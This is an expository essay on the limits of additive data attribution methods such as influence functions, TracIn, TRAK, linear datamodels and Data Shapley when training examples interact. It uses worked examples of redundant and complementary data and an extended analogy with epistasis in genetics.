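# Interacting training examples and the limits of additive data attribution

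## What additive data attribution assumes

Data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on its training data. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce its errors on a set of examples, and much of the model's later behaviour comes from those examples. An engineer may want to find the mislabelled images behind a wrong classification, and a company that licenses text from several publishers may want to know how much each archive contributed. In *A Survey of Data Attribution*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) split the task into a behaviour to explain, a set of training entities to credit, and a measure of influence that connects them. Data valuation and influence analysis are other names for much the same work.

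Data attribution methods usually give each training example a score. As Park, Georgiev and colleagues observed in *TRAK* (2023), the vast majority of these methods are additive, meaning that they take the importance of a group of examples, such as all the documents from one publisher, to be the sum of the importances of its members. The sum is right if each example's effect doesn't depend on what else the model trains on. It is wrong when two examples carry the same information, when one is useless without the other, or when one undoes the other's effect.

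### Retraining and the subset function

An attribution score should measure a counterfactual effect. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change without a single training point. The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the point, training again and comparing the predictions. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, point out that retraining works for any kind of model, whereas gradient-based shortcuts all rest on stronger assumptions. But retraining takes n + 1 training runs for n examples, and most researchers lack the resources for even a second run of the largest models. In practice, people use estimates and check them against retraining on models small enough to retrain, so retraining serves as the ground truth.

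The comparison can extend to any subset of the training data, not just the full set with one example missing. An experimenter divides the data into units, such as examples, documents or publishers' archives, and includes or leaves out each unit as a whole. For a fixed learning algorithm, the outcome v(S) is a chosen number measured on the model trained on a subset S of the units, such as its loss (the error that training tries to reduce) on a particular test example. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) studies this function one test example at a time. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes it from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is the payoff that a coalition S of players can earn, and sets v(empty) to 0. An empty S can stand for either an untrained model or a model trained on a fixed body of other data. This choice of reference,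 like the scale of the outcome, can change whether the units appear to interact.

The subset function contains the answer to every question about adding or removing units, and it is enormous. Twenty units have a little over a million subsets. An additive method compresses all of this into one score per unit, aᵢ, and predicts

v(S) ≈ v(empty) + Σ aᵢ,

where the sum runs over the units in S. For the prediction to be exact, unit i must change the outcome by aᵢ whichever other units are present.

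### How five methods arrive at a score

An influence function estimates how deleting a training example would change a model, without retraining it. Koh and Liang calculated how the best-fitting parameters move when the weight of one example in the training objective changes by a tiny amount, then extrapolated to full removal. The calculation uses the gradient of the example's loss, which gives the direction in which the example pulls the parameters, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures the loss's curvature. The parameters move less in directions where the curvature is higher. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped and has a single lowest point. For a logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates for the 500 most influential training images closely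 matched the results of actual retraining. Deep networks don't satisfy the convexity assumption, and Deng and colleagues cite evidence that influence estimates for them track a version of leave-one-out that also keeps the model's predictions near their old values.

TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), follows the training run instead. Each time the optimiser takes a step on a training example, the loss on the test example changes slightly, and TracIn attributes that change to the training example. In the idealised version, with one example per step, these attributions add up exactly to the total fall in test loss over the run. The working version approximates each change by the step size times the dot product of the training and test examples' gradients. It evaluates the gradients only at a few saved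 checkpoints, which may reduce accuracy, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Even the exact attributions describe only one run. If an example were removed, every later step would start from different parameters, so its attribution doesn't predict the outcome of a run without it.

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, replaces the network with something close to a logistic regression. It treats the model's output as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values, so the gradient of the output on an example can serve as that example's list of features. A random projection shortens these very long lists. A standard formula for leave-one-out effects in logistic regression then gives each training example a score, and TRAK averages over several trained models to reduce noise. The outcome is the margin, the log-odds of the correct label. TRAK omits a correction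 term that made little difference in tests, and Deng and colleagues find algebraically that without this term the formula is essentially that of an influence function.

A linear datamodel is fitted to the results of actual retraining. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. For every test image they recorded a margin, which they defined as the raw score of the correct label minus that of the highest-scoring wrong label. They then fitted a linear regression for each test image that predicts the margin from 50,000 zero-or-one indicators of whether each training image was present. The regression weights are the attribution scores. On new random subsets, the predictions correlated with the true average margins at above 0.99, so a sum of scores can predict the average margin for subsets of that kind very well. A particular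 pair of training images could still interact strongly, because any one pair contributes little to the variation among random halves.

Data Shapley, from *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019), applies a rule for dividing a payoff among players to training data. The Shapley value of unit i is the change in the outcome when unit i is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the training units one at a time. Computing it exactly takes a number of training runs that grows exponentially with the number of units, so Ghorbani and Zou sample orders at random. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents Data Shapley as a remedy for leave-one-out, which overlooks interactions between data points. Interactions do affect the Shapley average, but it may not be possible to recover them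 from it.

The additivity axiom for Shapley values, as Ghorbani and Zou state it, concerns performance scores, not groups of training units. If the outcome is the sum of the results on two test examples, a unit's value is the sum of its values for the two. This can cause confusion, because Park and colleagues list Shapley values among the methods that take additivity as an axiom. The values of all the units do add up to the outcome of training on everything, minus v(empty), but no axiom makes the values within a smaller group add up to the outcome of training on that group.

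### Why influence functions add up

Influence functions are the instructive case, because their additivity is a by-product of the calculus. The derivation for a group, which Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) set out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, takes a few lines. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on training example i at parameters θ, let L(θ) be the average loss over all N examples, and let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise L. To remove a group G, give its members an extra weight ε and let θ(ε) minimise

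L(θ) + ε Σ ℓᵢ(θ),

where the sum, here and below, runs over the examples in G. At ε = 0 this is ordinary training. At ε = −1/N the group's losses cancel out of the average, and θ(−1/N) is what retraining without G would give. Nothing is approximate so far. If f(θ) is the outcome at parameters θ, the true effect of removing the group is f(θ(−1/N)) − f(θ₀).

At a minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

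[∇²L + ε Σ ∇²ℓᵢ] θ′(ε) = −Σ ∇ℓᵢ,

with every derivative evaluated at θ(ε). Now set ε = 0. The second term in the bracket vanishes, the bracket becomes the Hessian H of the full training loss, and

θ′(0) = −H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ,

where gᵢ is the gradient of ℓᵢ at θ₀. The influence function follows this tangent all the way to ε = −1/N, which gives a parameter shift of (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ. A second linear step turns the shift in parameters into a change in outcome:

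estimated effect of removing G = (1/N) ∇f(θ₀) · H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ = Σ [(1/N) ∇f(θ₀) · H⁻¹ gᵢ].

Each bracket on the right is the influence of one example, so the estimate for the group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Heo and colleagues call this additivity "a consequence of the first-order approximation". The derivation supports this, since the exact effect, f(θ(−1/N)) − f(θ₀), need not split into a sum.

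Away from ε = 0, the bracket contains the curvature of the group's own losses, so the shift due to one member depends on which others are removed with it. The first linear step drops this dependence. Suppose the training set contains two copies of an unusual example. If one copy is removed, the other still holds the parameters in place, but if both are removed, nothing does. The tangent uses the same H, computed with both copies, in either case. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, restore the dependence by using the Hessian of the remaining data, and on their datasets the result came close to the actual effect of retraining. The second linear step drops the curvature of f, which would also multiply the shifts of different examples together. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box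 Predictions*, restore second-order terms for the path of the parameters, and Heo and colleagues restore them for the outcome.

Additive estimates can be useful even when the additive assumption is wrong. Koh and colleagues built 1,700 groups of training examples for each of five datasets. The groups ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the data, and most consisted of examples that were similar or jointly influential. They removed each group, retrained a logistic regression and compared the actual effect with the influence estimate. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the estimates were much less accurate about the size of the effects. Errors could be large, and the estimates were mostly too small. Summing influences may therefore be a good way to find which of several data sources matters most to a simple model, but it may not show how much a source matters. The high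 rank correlation is also an empirical result, and Koh and colleagues showed that it need not hold in general.

### Two pairs with the same scores

For two units, the departure from a sum is a single number. Their interaction is

v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(empty),

where v(12) is the outcome with both units present. It is the joint gain, v(12) − v(empty), less the two separate gains. Let a higher outcome be better. Units are redundant if one can stand in for the other, so that adding both gives less than the sum and the interaction is negative. They are complementary if they work only, or better, together, which makes the interaction positive. When the outcome is a loss, where lower is better, the signs swap. A negative interaction does not prove redundancy, though. If unit 1 teaches the model a correct answer and unit 2 contradicts it, the pair can also do worse than the sum of its parts.

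Two small cases show the consequences for additive scores. In both, the outcome is 1 if the model answers a test question correctly and 0 otherwise, and v(empty) = 0.

Suppose first that units 1 and 2 are copies of one document that states the answer. Either copy is enough, so v(1) = v(2) = v(12) = 1. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

Now suppose the question is which river flows through a certain novelist's birthplace. Unit 1 names the town where the novelist was born, and unit 2 names the river that flows through it. A model trained on only one of these units cannot answer, but a model trained on both can, so v(1) = v(2) = 0 and v(12) = 1. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1.

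| | Redundant pair | Complementary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |
| Sum of the gains from adding each unit alone | 2 | 0 |
| Actual gain from adding both | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the drops from removing each unit alone | 0 | 2 |
| Actual drop from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each unit | ½ | ½ |

Starting from nothing, adding either copy raises the outcome from 0 to 1, so the separate gains sum to 2, but adding both raises it by only 1. Removing either copy from the full training set changes nothing because the other remains, so the separate drops sum to 0, but removing both lowers the outcome by 1. The complementary pair reverses both errors. Neither document raises the outcome alone, so the separate gains sum to 0, and removing either one lowers the outcome from 1 to 0, so the separate drops sum to 2. The actual joint gain and joint drop are both 1. In general, the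 joint gain for any two units equals the sum of their separate gains plus the interaction, and the joint drop equals the sum of their separate drops minus the interaction.

This explains why two claims about additive scoring seem to contradict each other. Heo and colleagues write that it overestimates the effect of near-duplicates because it counts their overlap twice. Hammoudeh and Lowd report the opposite for groups of related examples, whose total influence often exceeds the sum of the individual influences. Heo and colleagues are considering examples added to the training set, while Hammoudeh and Lowd are considering examples removed from it. An additive score measured by adding examples is therefore unreliable for predicting the effect of removing them, and vice versa. Influence functions approximate removal from the full set, so they give near-duplicates too little credit as a group.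 Garima and colleagues object to leave-one-out for the same reason, since deleting one of several copies is likely to have no effect even if the copies together matter a great deal.

The Shapley value averages a unit's contribution over the two orders in which a pair of units can arrive. If unit 1 comes first, it adds v(1) − v(empty); if it comes second, it adds v(12) − v(2). The average is (1 + 0)/2 for the redundant pair and (0 + 1)/2 for the complementary pair, and by symmetry unit 2 has the same value. Every unit in both pairs therefore scores one half, as would each unit of a perfectly additive pair with v(1) = v(2) = ½ and v(12) = 1. With two units, the Shapley value is the separate gain plus half the interaction, and the scores alone are not enough to recover the two terms. This matters if there is room to keep only one document, because one document retains all the value of the redundant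 pair but none of the value of the complementary pair, even though the scores are identical.

A linear datamodel does no better. A least-squares fit to all four subsets gives each unit a weight of ½ in both cases, and only the constant term differs (+¼ for the redundant pair, −¼ for the complementary one).

Wang and colleagues extend the point to three clients who pool data drawn from three sources. In the first case, each client holds data from a different source, and v(S) is one third of the number of clients in S. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both hold the same data from two of the sources, and client 3 holds data from the third. All three Shapley values are one third in both cases. Yet clients 1 and 2 together achieve 2/3 in both cases, while clients 1 and 3 achieve 2/3 in the first and 1 in the second. Someone choosing two of the three clients needs to know how each pair performs,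 but can't determine this from the Shapley values.

Wang and colleagues prove that for any list of scores and any two datasets under comparison, there are two subset functions that have those scores as their Shapley values but disagree about which dataset is better. No rule that compares datasets using Shapley values alone can therefore guarantee better results than guessing. More computation would not help, because the proof already assumes the values are exact. However, the proof covers every possible subset function, and Shapley values may work better for those that arise in practice. Suppose the data consist of clean and corrupted examples, and replacing a corrupted example with a clean one never makes the model worse. They show that choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values then gives the best training set of the same size as the clean part. This fits the good record of such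 scores in finding mislabelled data, a task in which the quality of each example matters more than which other examples are in the dataset.

### The same problem among genes

Geneticists met this difficulty long before machine learning researchers did. A genetic variant is a difference in DNA between individuals, and its effect on a trait such as flower colour can depend on which other variants the individual carries, a dependence called epistasis. Both of the pairs above have counterparts in textbook crosses. Certain sweet peas have two complementary genes, and their flowers are purple if the plant carries a working version of both and white otherwise. Shepherd's purse, a common weed, has two redundant genes, either of which is enough to make its seed capsules triangular, so only plants that lack both have rounded capsules.

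The analogy with genetics is close. A variant corresponds to a training unit, the set of variants an organism carries to S, and the trait to the outcome. A geneticist who compares a double mutant with the two single mutants and the original strain computes the same four-term interaction. Additive scores correspond to the per-variant effects that breeders and medical geneticists sum to predict a trait. Methods for detecting and measuring epistasis could therefore be tried on training data, subject to two differences between the settings.

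Machine learning researchers have more experimental control than human geneticists. Nearby variants in a human genome tend to be inherited together, so it can be hard to tell which of them affects a trait. Geneticists can cross plants or edit yeast, but they cannot assign genomes to people at random. Whoever controls a training run can assign data at random, as Ilyas and colleagues did with their random halves, and can create any combination of units, including ones that would never arise on their own. The obstacle is the compute that retraining requires.

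The other difference is that the training set does not fully determine the outcome. A random seed sets the starting parameters and usually the order of examples, so two runs on identical data can give different results on the same test example. Ilyas and colleagues therefore treat the outcome as a random variable, and v(S) must mean its average over runs. This noise makes interactions harder to measure than single effects. If independent runs have variance σ² and an experimenter averages k of them for each subset, the effect of one unit is a difference between two averages and has variance 2σ²/k. An interaction combines four averages and has variance 4σ²/k. Measuring it as precisely as a single effect takes twice as many runs per subset on twice as many subsets, or four times as many runs in all. Averaging over runs also treats order as noise, which is not always right. If one document helps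 the model only when it comes after another, the two orders produce different models from the same S.

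## Choosing the reference dataset, outcome scale and training unit

Whether two training documents interact depends on which dataset the experimenter adds them to or removes them from, which number is used as the outcome, and how much text counts as one unit. The same two documents can therefore interact in one analysis and not in another, even if both analyses concern the same data and learning algorithm. A report that two documents interact is hard to interpret unless it specifies all three choices.

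### The reference dataset

Take the redundant pair, in which either copy of a document is enough for a correct answer. Let zᵢ be 1 if unit i is in the training set and 0 if it isn't. Then

v = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂.

The coefficients here describe additions to an empty training set. Each copy contributes 1 by itself, and the product term subtracts 1 when both are present. To describe removals from the full set instead, let rᵢ = 1 − zᵢ, so that rᵢ is 1 if unit i is missing. The same function becomes

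v = 1 − r₁r₂.

Neither unit has an effect of its own any more, and only an interaction between the removals remains.

A third option is to measure effects from the average over all subsets, in which each unit is present half the time. Let xᵢ be +1 if unit i is present and −1 if it is absent:

v = 3/4 + x₁/4 + x₂/4 − x₁x₂/4.

The constant is the average outcome over the four subsets. Adding unit 1 moves x₁ from −1 to +1, which raises the outcome by 1/2 on average.

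Mathematicians call the numbers in this last expansion Fourier coefficients, or Walsh–Hadamard coefficients when each variable has only two values. Every subset function of n units has exactly one such expansion, with one coefficient for each of the 2ⁿ sets of units. The coefficient for a set T is the average, over all subsets, of the outcome times the product of the xᵢ for the units in T. For a pair, the coefficient is a quarter of the average interaction.

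| Reference | Redundant pair | Complementary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ | z₁z₂ |
| Full set | 1 − r₁r₂ | 1 − r₁ − r₂ + r₁r₂ |
| Average half-sized subset | 3/4 + x₁/4 + x₂/4 − x₁x₂/4 | 1/4 + x₁/4 + x₂/4 + x₁x₂/4 |

With only two units, the reference changes the single effects but leaves the interaction at −1 or +1, apart from the factor of four. With three or more units, the reference changes the interaction as well. For example, if there are three copies of the document and copy 3 is absent, copies 1 and 2 have an interaction of −1, as before. If copy 3 is present, the model answers correctly with or without the other two, so their interaction is 0. Averaging over the two cases gives an interaction of −1/2.

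An experimenter can also move the reference gradually by changing the probability p with which random training subsets include each unit. In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) extend the Fourier expansion to any p by replacing xᵢ with (xᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ = 2p − 1 and σ² = 4p(1 − p) are the mean and variance of xᵢ. They prove that each unit's weight in the best-fitting linear datamodel equals its average effect at that p. Each copy in the redundant pair has an effect only when the other is absent, so its weight is 1 − p. This weight is 0.9 at p = 0.1, close to the effect of 1 measured from the empty set, and 0.1 at p = 0.9, close to the effect of 0 measured from the full set.

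The same thing happens in populations, where a variant's frequency corresponds to p. The essay *Beneath the surface of the sum* considers a trait that is the product of two genes' contributions. An additive model captures 17% of the trait's variation when the variants have a frequency of 5% and 80% when their frequency is 50%, although the biology is identical.

Each reference suits a different question. The empty set suits someone assembling data who wants to know what a document would add. *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning* (Beentjes and Khamseh, 2020) also uses this convention, defining the interaction of two treatments with every other treatment set to zero. But a literally empty reference requires models trained on almost no data, which may behave quite unlike a useful model. It is more sensible to treat a fixed body of other data as the "empty" set,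 or to start from an already trained model and train it further on the new documents.

The full training set is a suitable reference for questions about a model that already exists, such as what would change if a publisher withdrew its archive. The main difficulty is redundancy, which cannot be detected by removing training units one at a time.

The average subset is the easiest to study because every training run contributes to every coefficient, and the resulting additive prediction has the lowest possible mean squared error over the random subsets. But the effects describe models trained on half the data. Saunshi and colleagues acknowledge that a function could in principle behave very differently at p = 0.5 and p = 0.6, although they expect 20% more data to make little difference to most trained networks.

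### The dispute over reference-free analysis

Geneticists have argued about this choice, and both sides have used the complementary pair as an example. *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (Park, Metzger and Thornton, 2024) compares two ways of describing how a protein's sequence determines its function. A reference-based analysis treats one sequence as the "wild type" and describes every other sequence by its mutations from it. A reference-free analysis measures effects relative to the average over all sequences. In the paper's two-site example, the choice of wild type determines whether single mutations explain none or most of the variation in function, and it also changes the sign of the interaction.

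They also object that reference-based effects are sensitive to noise. An interaction among k mutations combines 2ᵏ measurements, so its variance is 2ᵏ times that of one measurement. Across 20 experimental datasets, reference-based models of up to three-way interactions had a median R² (the share of variation explained) below 0.2 on the remaining variants, while reference-free models with only single and pair effects reached a median of 0.96. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* similarly objects that effects measured on one sequence are accurate for that sequence and its near relatives but predict the rest poorly.

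Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), who had produced several of the 20 datasets, replied to a preprint of the paper in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They agree that subtracting individual measurements is a poor way to calculate interactions, but point out that most of the original studies instead fitted a model with 0/1 variables to all the data by least squares. Such a model makes exactly the same predictions as one with ±1 variables, because any expansion in one set of variables that includes all terms up to some degree can be rewritten in the other using xᵢ = 2zᵢ − 1. They confirmed this on simulated data with noise and missing measurements, and on one of their antibody datasets.

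Park, Metzger and Thornton also object to least squares in the published version of their paper, because the fitted coefficients are no longer the effects at the reference. For the complementary pair, the true single effects from the empty set are 0, but a least-squares fit without the interaction term gives each unit a coefficient of ½. Dupic and colleagues accept that the coefficients have their intended meaning only if the model includes most of the relevant interactions. So the two sides agree about the mathematics, and much of their remaining dispute is about which quantities are worth knowing.

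For training data, the equivalence has a catch. A model that leaves out a small high-degree term may predict most subsets tolerably and still give the wrong answer at the full set. With three copies of a document, the Fourier expansion is

v = 7/8 + (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/8 − (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃)/8 + x₁x₂x₃/8.

If an analyst drops the last term, the prediction is off by only 1/8 on every subset. The prediction is 7/8 for the full set and 9/8 with one copy missing, so the model predicts that deleting a copy will raise the outcome by 1/4, when the outcome doesn't change. Anyone who wants the effect of deleting a particular document from a particular corpus should check it with at least a few training runs on datasets close to that corpus.

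The equivalence also fails if the fitting method penalises large coefficients or favours models with few terms, as the sparse regression behind many datamodels does. Dupic and colleagues note that the better reference is then the one that makes the true coefficients simpler, as measured by the penalty. Ten copies of a document need a single interaction term when the analyst counts removals, but 1,023 terms when counting additions. Ten documents that work only together need 1,023 terms for removals and one for additions. A method that searches for a few strong interactions may therefore miss redundancy when counting additions and complementarity when counting removals.

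Dupic and colleagues recommend choosing the reference to suit the question. A biologist who studies how an antibody evolved from a known ancestor needs effects measured from that ancestor, whereas selection in a population that keeps reshuffling its genes acts on average effects. For training data, these correspond roughly to deciding about one existing corpus and setting a filtering rule for many future ones. Average effects can be badly misleading for a single case. *Beneath the surface of the sum* simulates a trait that depends on interactions among rare variants. Removing the variant with the largest average effect from each individual was meant to lower the trait, but often raised it.

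An interaction can be important even if it contributes little to the overall variation. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories*, used a computer to remove the interactions among three or more mutations from experimental data. These interactions had contributed little to the variation, but removing them noticeably changed the paths that evolution followed. Someone who builds a dataset by adding one source at a time, and keeps each source only if it helps, follows this kind of path.

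### The outcome scale

Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, and this alone can make training examples interact. Saunshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that can classify an unusual test item only after training on enough closely related examples. Suppose it answers correctly if at least three of five related examples are in the training set, and each is included independently with probability 0.9.

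An example changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other four are present. This has probability 6 × 0.9² × 0.1² = 0.0486, which is the example's average influence. Deleting an example has an effect only if it was present, so the additive prediction for deleting a group is 0.9 times the sum of the influences. For three examples, the predicted drop in accuracy is 0.9 × 3 × 0.0486 = 0.13. Accuracy actually falls from 0.99 to 0, because at most two examples are left and the model always fails.

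| Related examples deleted | Actual fall in accuracy | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.087 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.13 |

The interactions account for the whole discrepancy. Averaged over the random subsets, each pair has an interaction of −0.216, and the three examples together have a three-way interaction (the change in a pair's interaction when the third example is added) of 0.46. Saunshi and colleagues' formula for group influence amounts to

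fall = p × (sum of single effects) − p² × (sum of pair interactions) + p³ × (three-way interaction),

which gives 0.13 + 0.52 + 0.34 = 0.99.

Saunshi and colleagues argue that the gap can grow exponentially with the size of the group. For a majority threshold with p above ½, they derive a lower bound on the effect of deleting m examples, equal to the sum of their influences times (2(1 − p))^(1 − m)/m. The derivation relies on approximations for a large set of related examples, of which the deleted group is a small fraction, so it doesn't cover three examples out of five, where the formula would require an impossible drop in accuracy of at least 1.2. The exact calculation above shows a large discrepancy without these approximations.

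Changing the outcome scale can remove interactions like these entirely. Saunshi and colleagues replace the hard threshold with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The probability of a correct answer is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is a constant plus a fixed amount for each related example present. The log-odds of a correct answer, log(probability/(1 − probability)), equal u. Because u is a sum, every interaction is zero on this scale, and the additive formula for group effects holds exactly. This requires a curve of finite steepness, because a hard threshold gives probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, whose log-odds are infinite.

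For illustration, let u = 4k − 10, where k is the number of related examples present. The loss in the last row is the negative logarithm of the probability, the outcome usually measured in work on language models.

| Related examples present | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 10 | 6 | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| Probability | 0.99995 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Loss | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 6.00 |

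Each example adds 4 to the log-odds, whichever others are present. But removing one example from the full set lowers the probability by 0.002, removing a second lowers it by another 0.12, and removing a third by another 0.76. The loss hardly changes when an example is removed while the model is confidently right, but it is nearly additive once the model is confidently wrong.

This may partly explain why the linear datamodels of Ilyas and colleagues fit so well, since they predict a margin, which is close to a log-odds. But their margin compares the correct label with only the most likely other label, whereas the exact result requires comparing it with all the other labels together. Saunshi and colleagues' example is also additive in log-odds by construction, and real networks need not be. In their experiments on small image classifiers, additive models of the margin fitted worst for test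 images near the decision boundary, where the classifier is least certain.

### Global epistasis

Geneticists use the term "global epistasis" for interactions that come from the scale on which a trait is measured. *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (Schulte, Alqatari and colleagues, 2026) explains that in global epistasis, the measured trait is a nonlinear function of a hidden trait to which mutations contribute additively. The paper contrasts this with a network of specific interactions, which no single transformation can remove.

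Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, showed that a nonlinear scale can make additive effects look like interactions. They simulated five mutations with purely additive effects on a hidden trait P, then passed P through the saturating curve 3P/(1 + 2P). For example, if P starts at 0 and two mutations each add 0.25, either alone gives a measured value of 0.5, but both together give 0.75 instead of 1, an apparent interaction of −0.25. When they fitted an ordinary interaction model to all 32 combinations, it contained interactions among up to four mutations, all produced by the curve and none specific to the mutations involved.

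To correct for this, Sailer and Harms first plotted the measured trait against the additive prediction. A nonlinear scale makes the points follow a curve, while specific interactions move individual points off it. They fitted a curve to the plot, used it to linearize the data, and then estimated the interactions. In a simulation with both kinds of epistasis, the estimates had an R² of 0.93 with the true values, compared with 0.24 without the correction.

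Sailer and Harms then applied the method to seven experimental datasets. Five had a nonlinear scale. In one of these, on bacterial fitness, the correction nearly eliminated two large pair interactions and reversed the sign of 6 of the 27 epistatic coefficients. The nonlinearity in that dataset may have arisen because the original researchers used an assumed formula to convert measurements of antibiotic resistance into fitness values. Rescaling clearly removed an artefact in this case. Yet all seven datasets still had significant interactions among three or more mutations after the correction, which surprised them.

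Whether rescaling can remove an interaction depends on the direction of the effects. A strictly increasing transformation changes their size but never their sign. If a document helps the model in one context and hurts it in another, the interaction remains on every such scale. It also remains for exact duplicates, because adding the second copy has no effect before or after rescaling. But if each of two units always helps at least a little, some transformation will make that pair additive. A good additive fit to a single pair after rescaling is therefore no evidence about the scale, because the same transformation must work for many units at once. Sailer and Harms similarly warn that flexible curves can absorb all the variation and leave no interactions to find.

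### When rescaling hides an effect

Park, Metzger and Thornton fitted a sigmoid together with the mutations' effects to account for the upper and lower limits of what an experiment can measure. This raised the median R² of models without interactions from 0.59 to 0.92. The largest change was in a dataset of 65,536 antibody variants, 99.9% of which showed no measurable binding to a strain of influenza B. The mutations' individual effects explained 1% of the variation without the sigmoid and 97% with it.

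Dupic and colleagues interpret the same data differently. An antibody may need several mutations before it can bind at all, though each may do nothing alone, and they consider this one of the most important kinds of interaction. The sigmoid model replaces it with strong separate effects on a hidden scale, and assigns most variants binding strengths too weak to be physically meaningful. They also simulated 12 sites with additive effects, only four pair interactions and no nonlinear scale. The plot of measured against predicted values was still curved, and an analyst could easily mistake that curve for a limit of the instrument. Park, Metzger and Thornton ran a comparable check using interactions from a real dataset, and found that their sigmoid did not absorb them. The risk of mistaking interactions for a nonlinear scale appears to depend on the data and on the curve being fitted.

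A good fit may not show whether specific interactions or a global curve is the right explanation. In *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*, a model with specific interactions and a model with a global curve both fitted the same antibody data well, but they differed on which mutations were important. Two mutations that the best variant requires had strong effects in the first model and small ones in the second. Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues (2023) add in *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* that a global pattern can emerge from many small interactions. Programs such as *MoCHI* estimate the curve and the specific interactions together, which at least tests the two explanations against each other on the same data.

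Dupic and colleagues recommend asking, before transforming a trait, whether the effects of mutations should already add up in the trait as measured, whether the measurements lie within the instrument's range, whether a few specific interactions could explain the nonlinearity, and whether the transformation makes the model simpler. Where possible, they would measure the nonlinearity directly instead of estimating it from the fit.

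Machine learning has an advantage on this last point. A classifier computes its probabilities from raw scores by a known formula, so the experimenter can reverse that step by using log-odds. The scores also remain measurable when the probability is almost zero, unlike the binding of an antibody below the detection limit. For example, a model might need two documents to answer correctly, with log-odds of a correct answer of −10 with neither, −4 with either one and 2 with both. The documents are additive on this scale, because each adds 6. If the log-odds instead stay at −10 with either one alone, the documents interact on both the log-odds and probability scales. These two cases are hard to tell apart by accuracy, because the probability of a correct answer with one document is below 0.02 in both.

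Even in the additive case, a change in log-odds can be a poor measure of what a user of the model cares about. The model is almost always wrong with one document and right 88% of the time with both, so someone who can license only one would gain 6 units of log-odds but practically no correct answers. An example also gets as much credit for changing the log-odds from 10 to 6 as for changing them from 2 to −2, though only the second change makes the model's answers noticeably worse. A reasonable compromise is to model effects in log-odds, where they are more likely to add up, and convert the predictions to probabilities before making a decision.

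Because repeated training runs differ, converting their average log-odds to a probability can give a different result from averaging their probabilities. For example, two runs with log-odds of 10 and −2 average 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.98, but the average of their two probabilities is 0.56. An additive model can therefore predict the average log-odds perfectly and still overestimate how often a newly trained model will answer correctly, so accuracy predictions also need the spread across runs.

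### The training unit

Merging units is another way to make an interaction disappear. If an experimenter always includes or omits the two copies of a document together, z₁ and z₂ have the same value z. Since z² = z when z is 0 or 1, the redundant pair's function reduces to

v = z + z − z² = z.

Merging the two copies combines their single effects of 1 and 1 and their interaction of −1 into one effect of 1. In the Fourier expansion, x₁x₂ is always 1 when the copies are added or removed together, so its coefficient is added to the constant, and v = 1/2 + x/2. The merged unit's score is correct for both adding and removing it, but the unit can still interact with other units.

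The merged score no longer shows what each copy contributes. The complementary pair also reduces to z, so merging makes it indistinguishable from a pair of interchangeable documents. The score therefore lacks the information an engineer needs to delete redundant copies. A company also can't use it to divide a payment between two publishers who each supplied a copy, because the merged unit belongs to neither. Merging is more suitable for decisions about the content as a whole, such as whether the model should learn a particular fact.

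Convenient groupings, such as one unit per publisher's archive, may put redundant examples in different units. If two publishers each hold a copy of the same report, their archives interact just as the copies did. If one archive holds both copies, its score includes their interaction, which no longer appears as an interaction between units. Analyses by publisher and by topic can therefore both be correct even if they differ on whether a corpus contains interactions.

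Larger units also make rare events easier to observe. In the threshold example, less than 1% of random subsets with p = 0.9 contain too few related examples, so only about nine of 1,000 training runs would show the model failing. If the experimenter merges all five examples and includes the merged unit with the same probability, it is missing from about 100 runs. Merging also reduces the number of combinations to consider. For example, merging 20 documents into ten pairs reduces the number of possible pairwise interactions from 190 to 45. However, the experimenter can no longer tell how many of the five examples the model needs.

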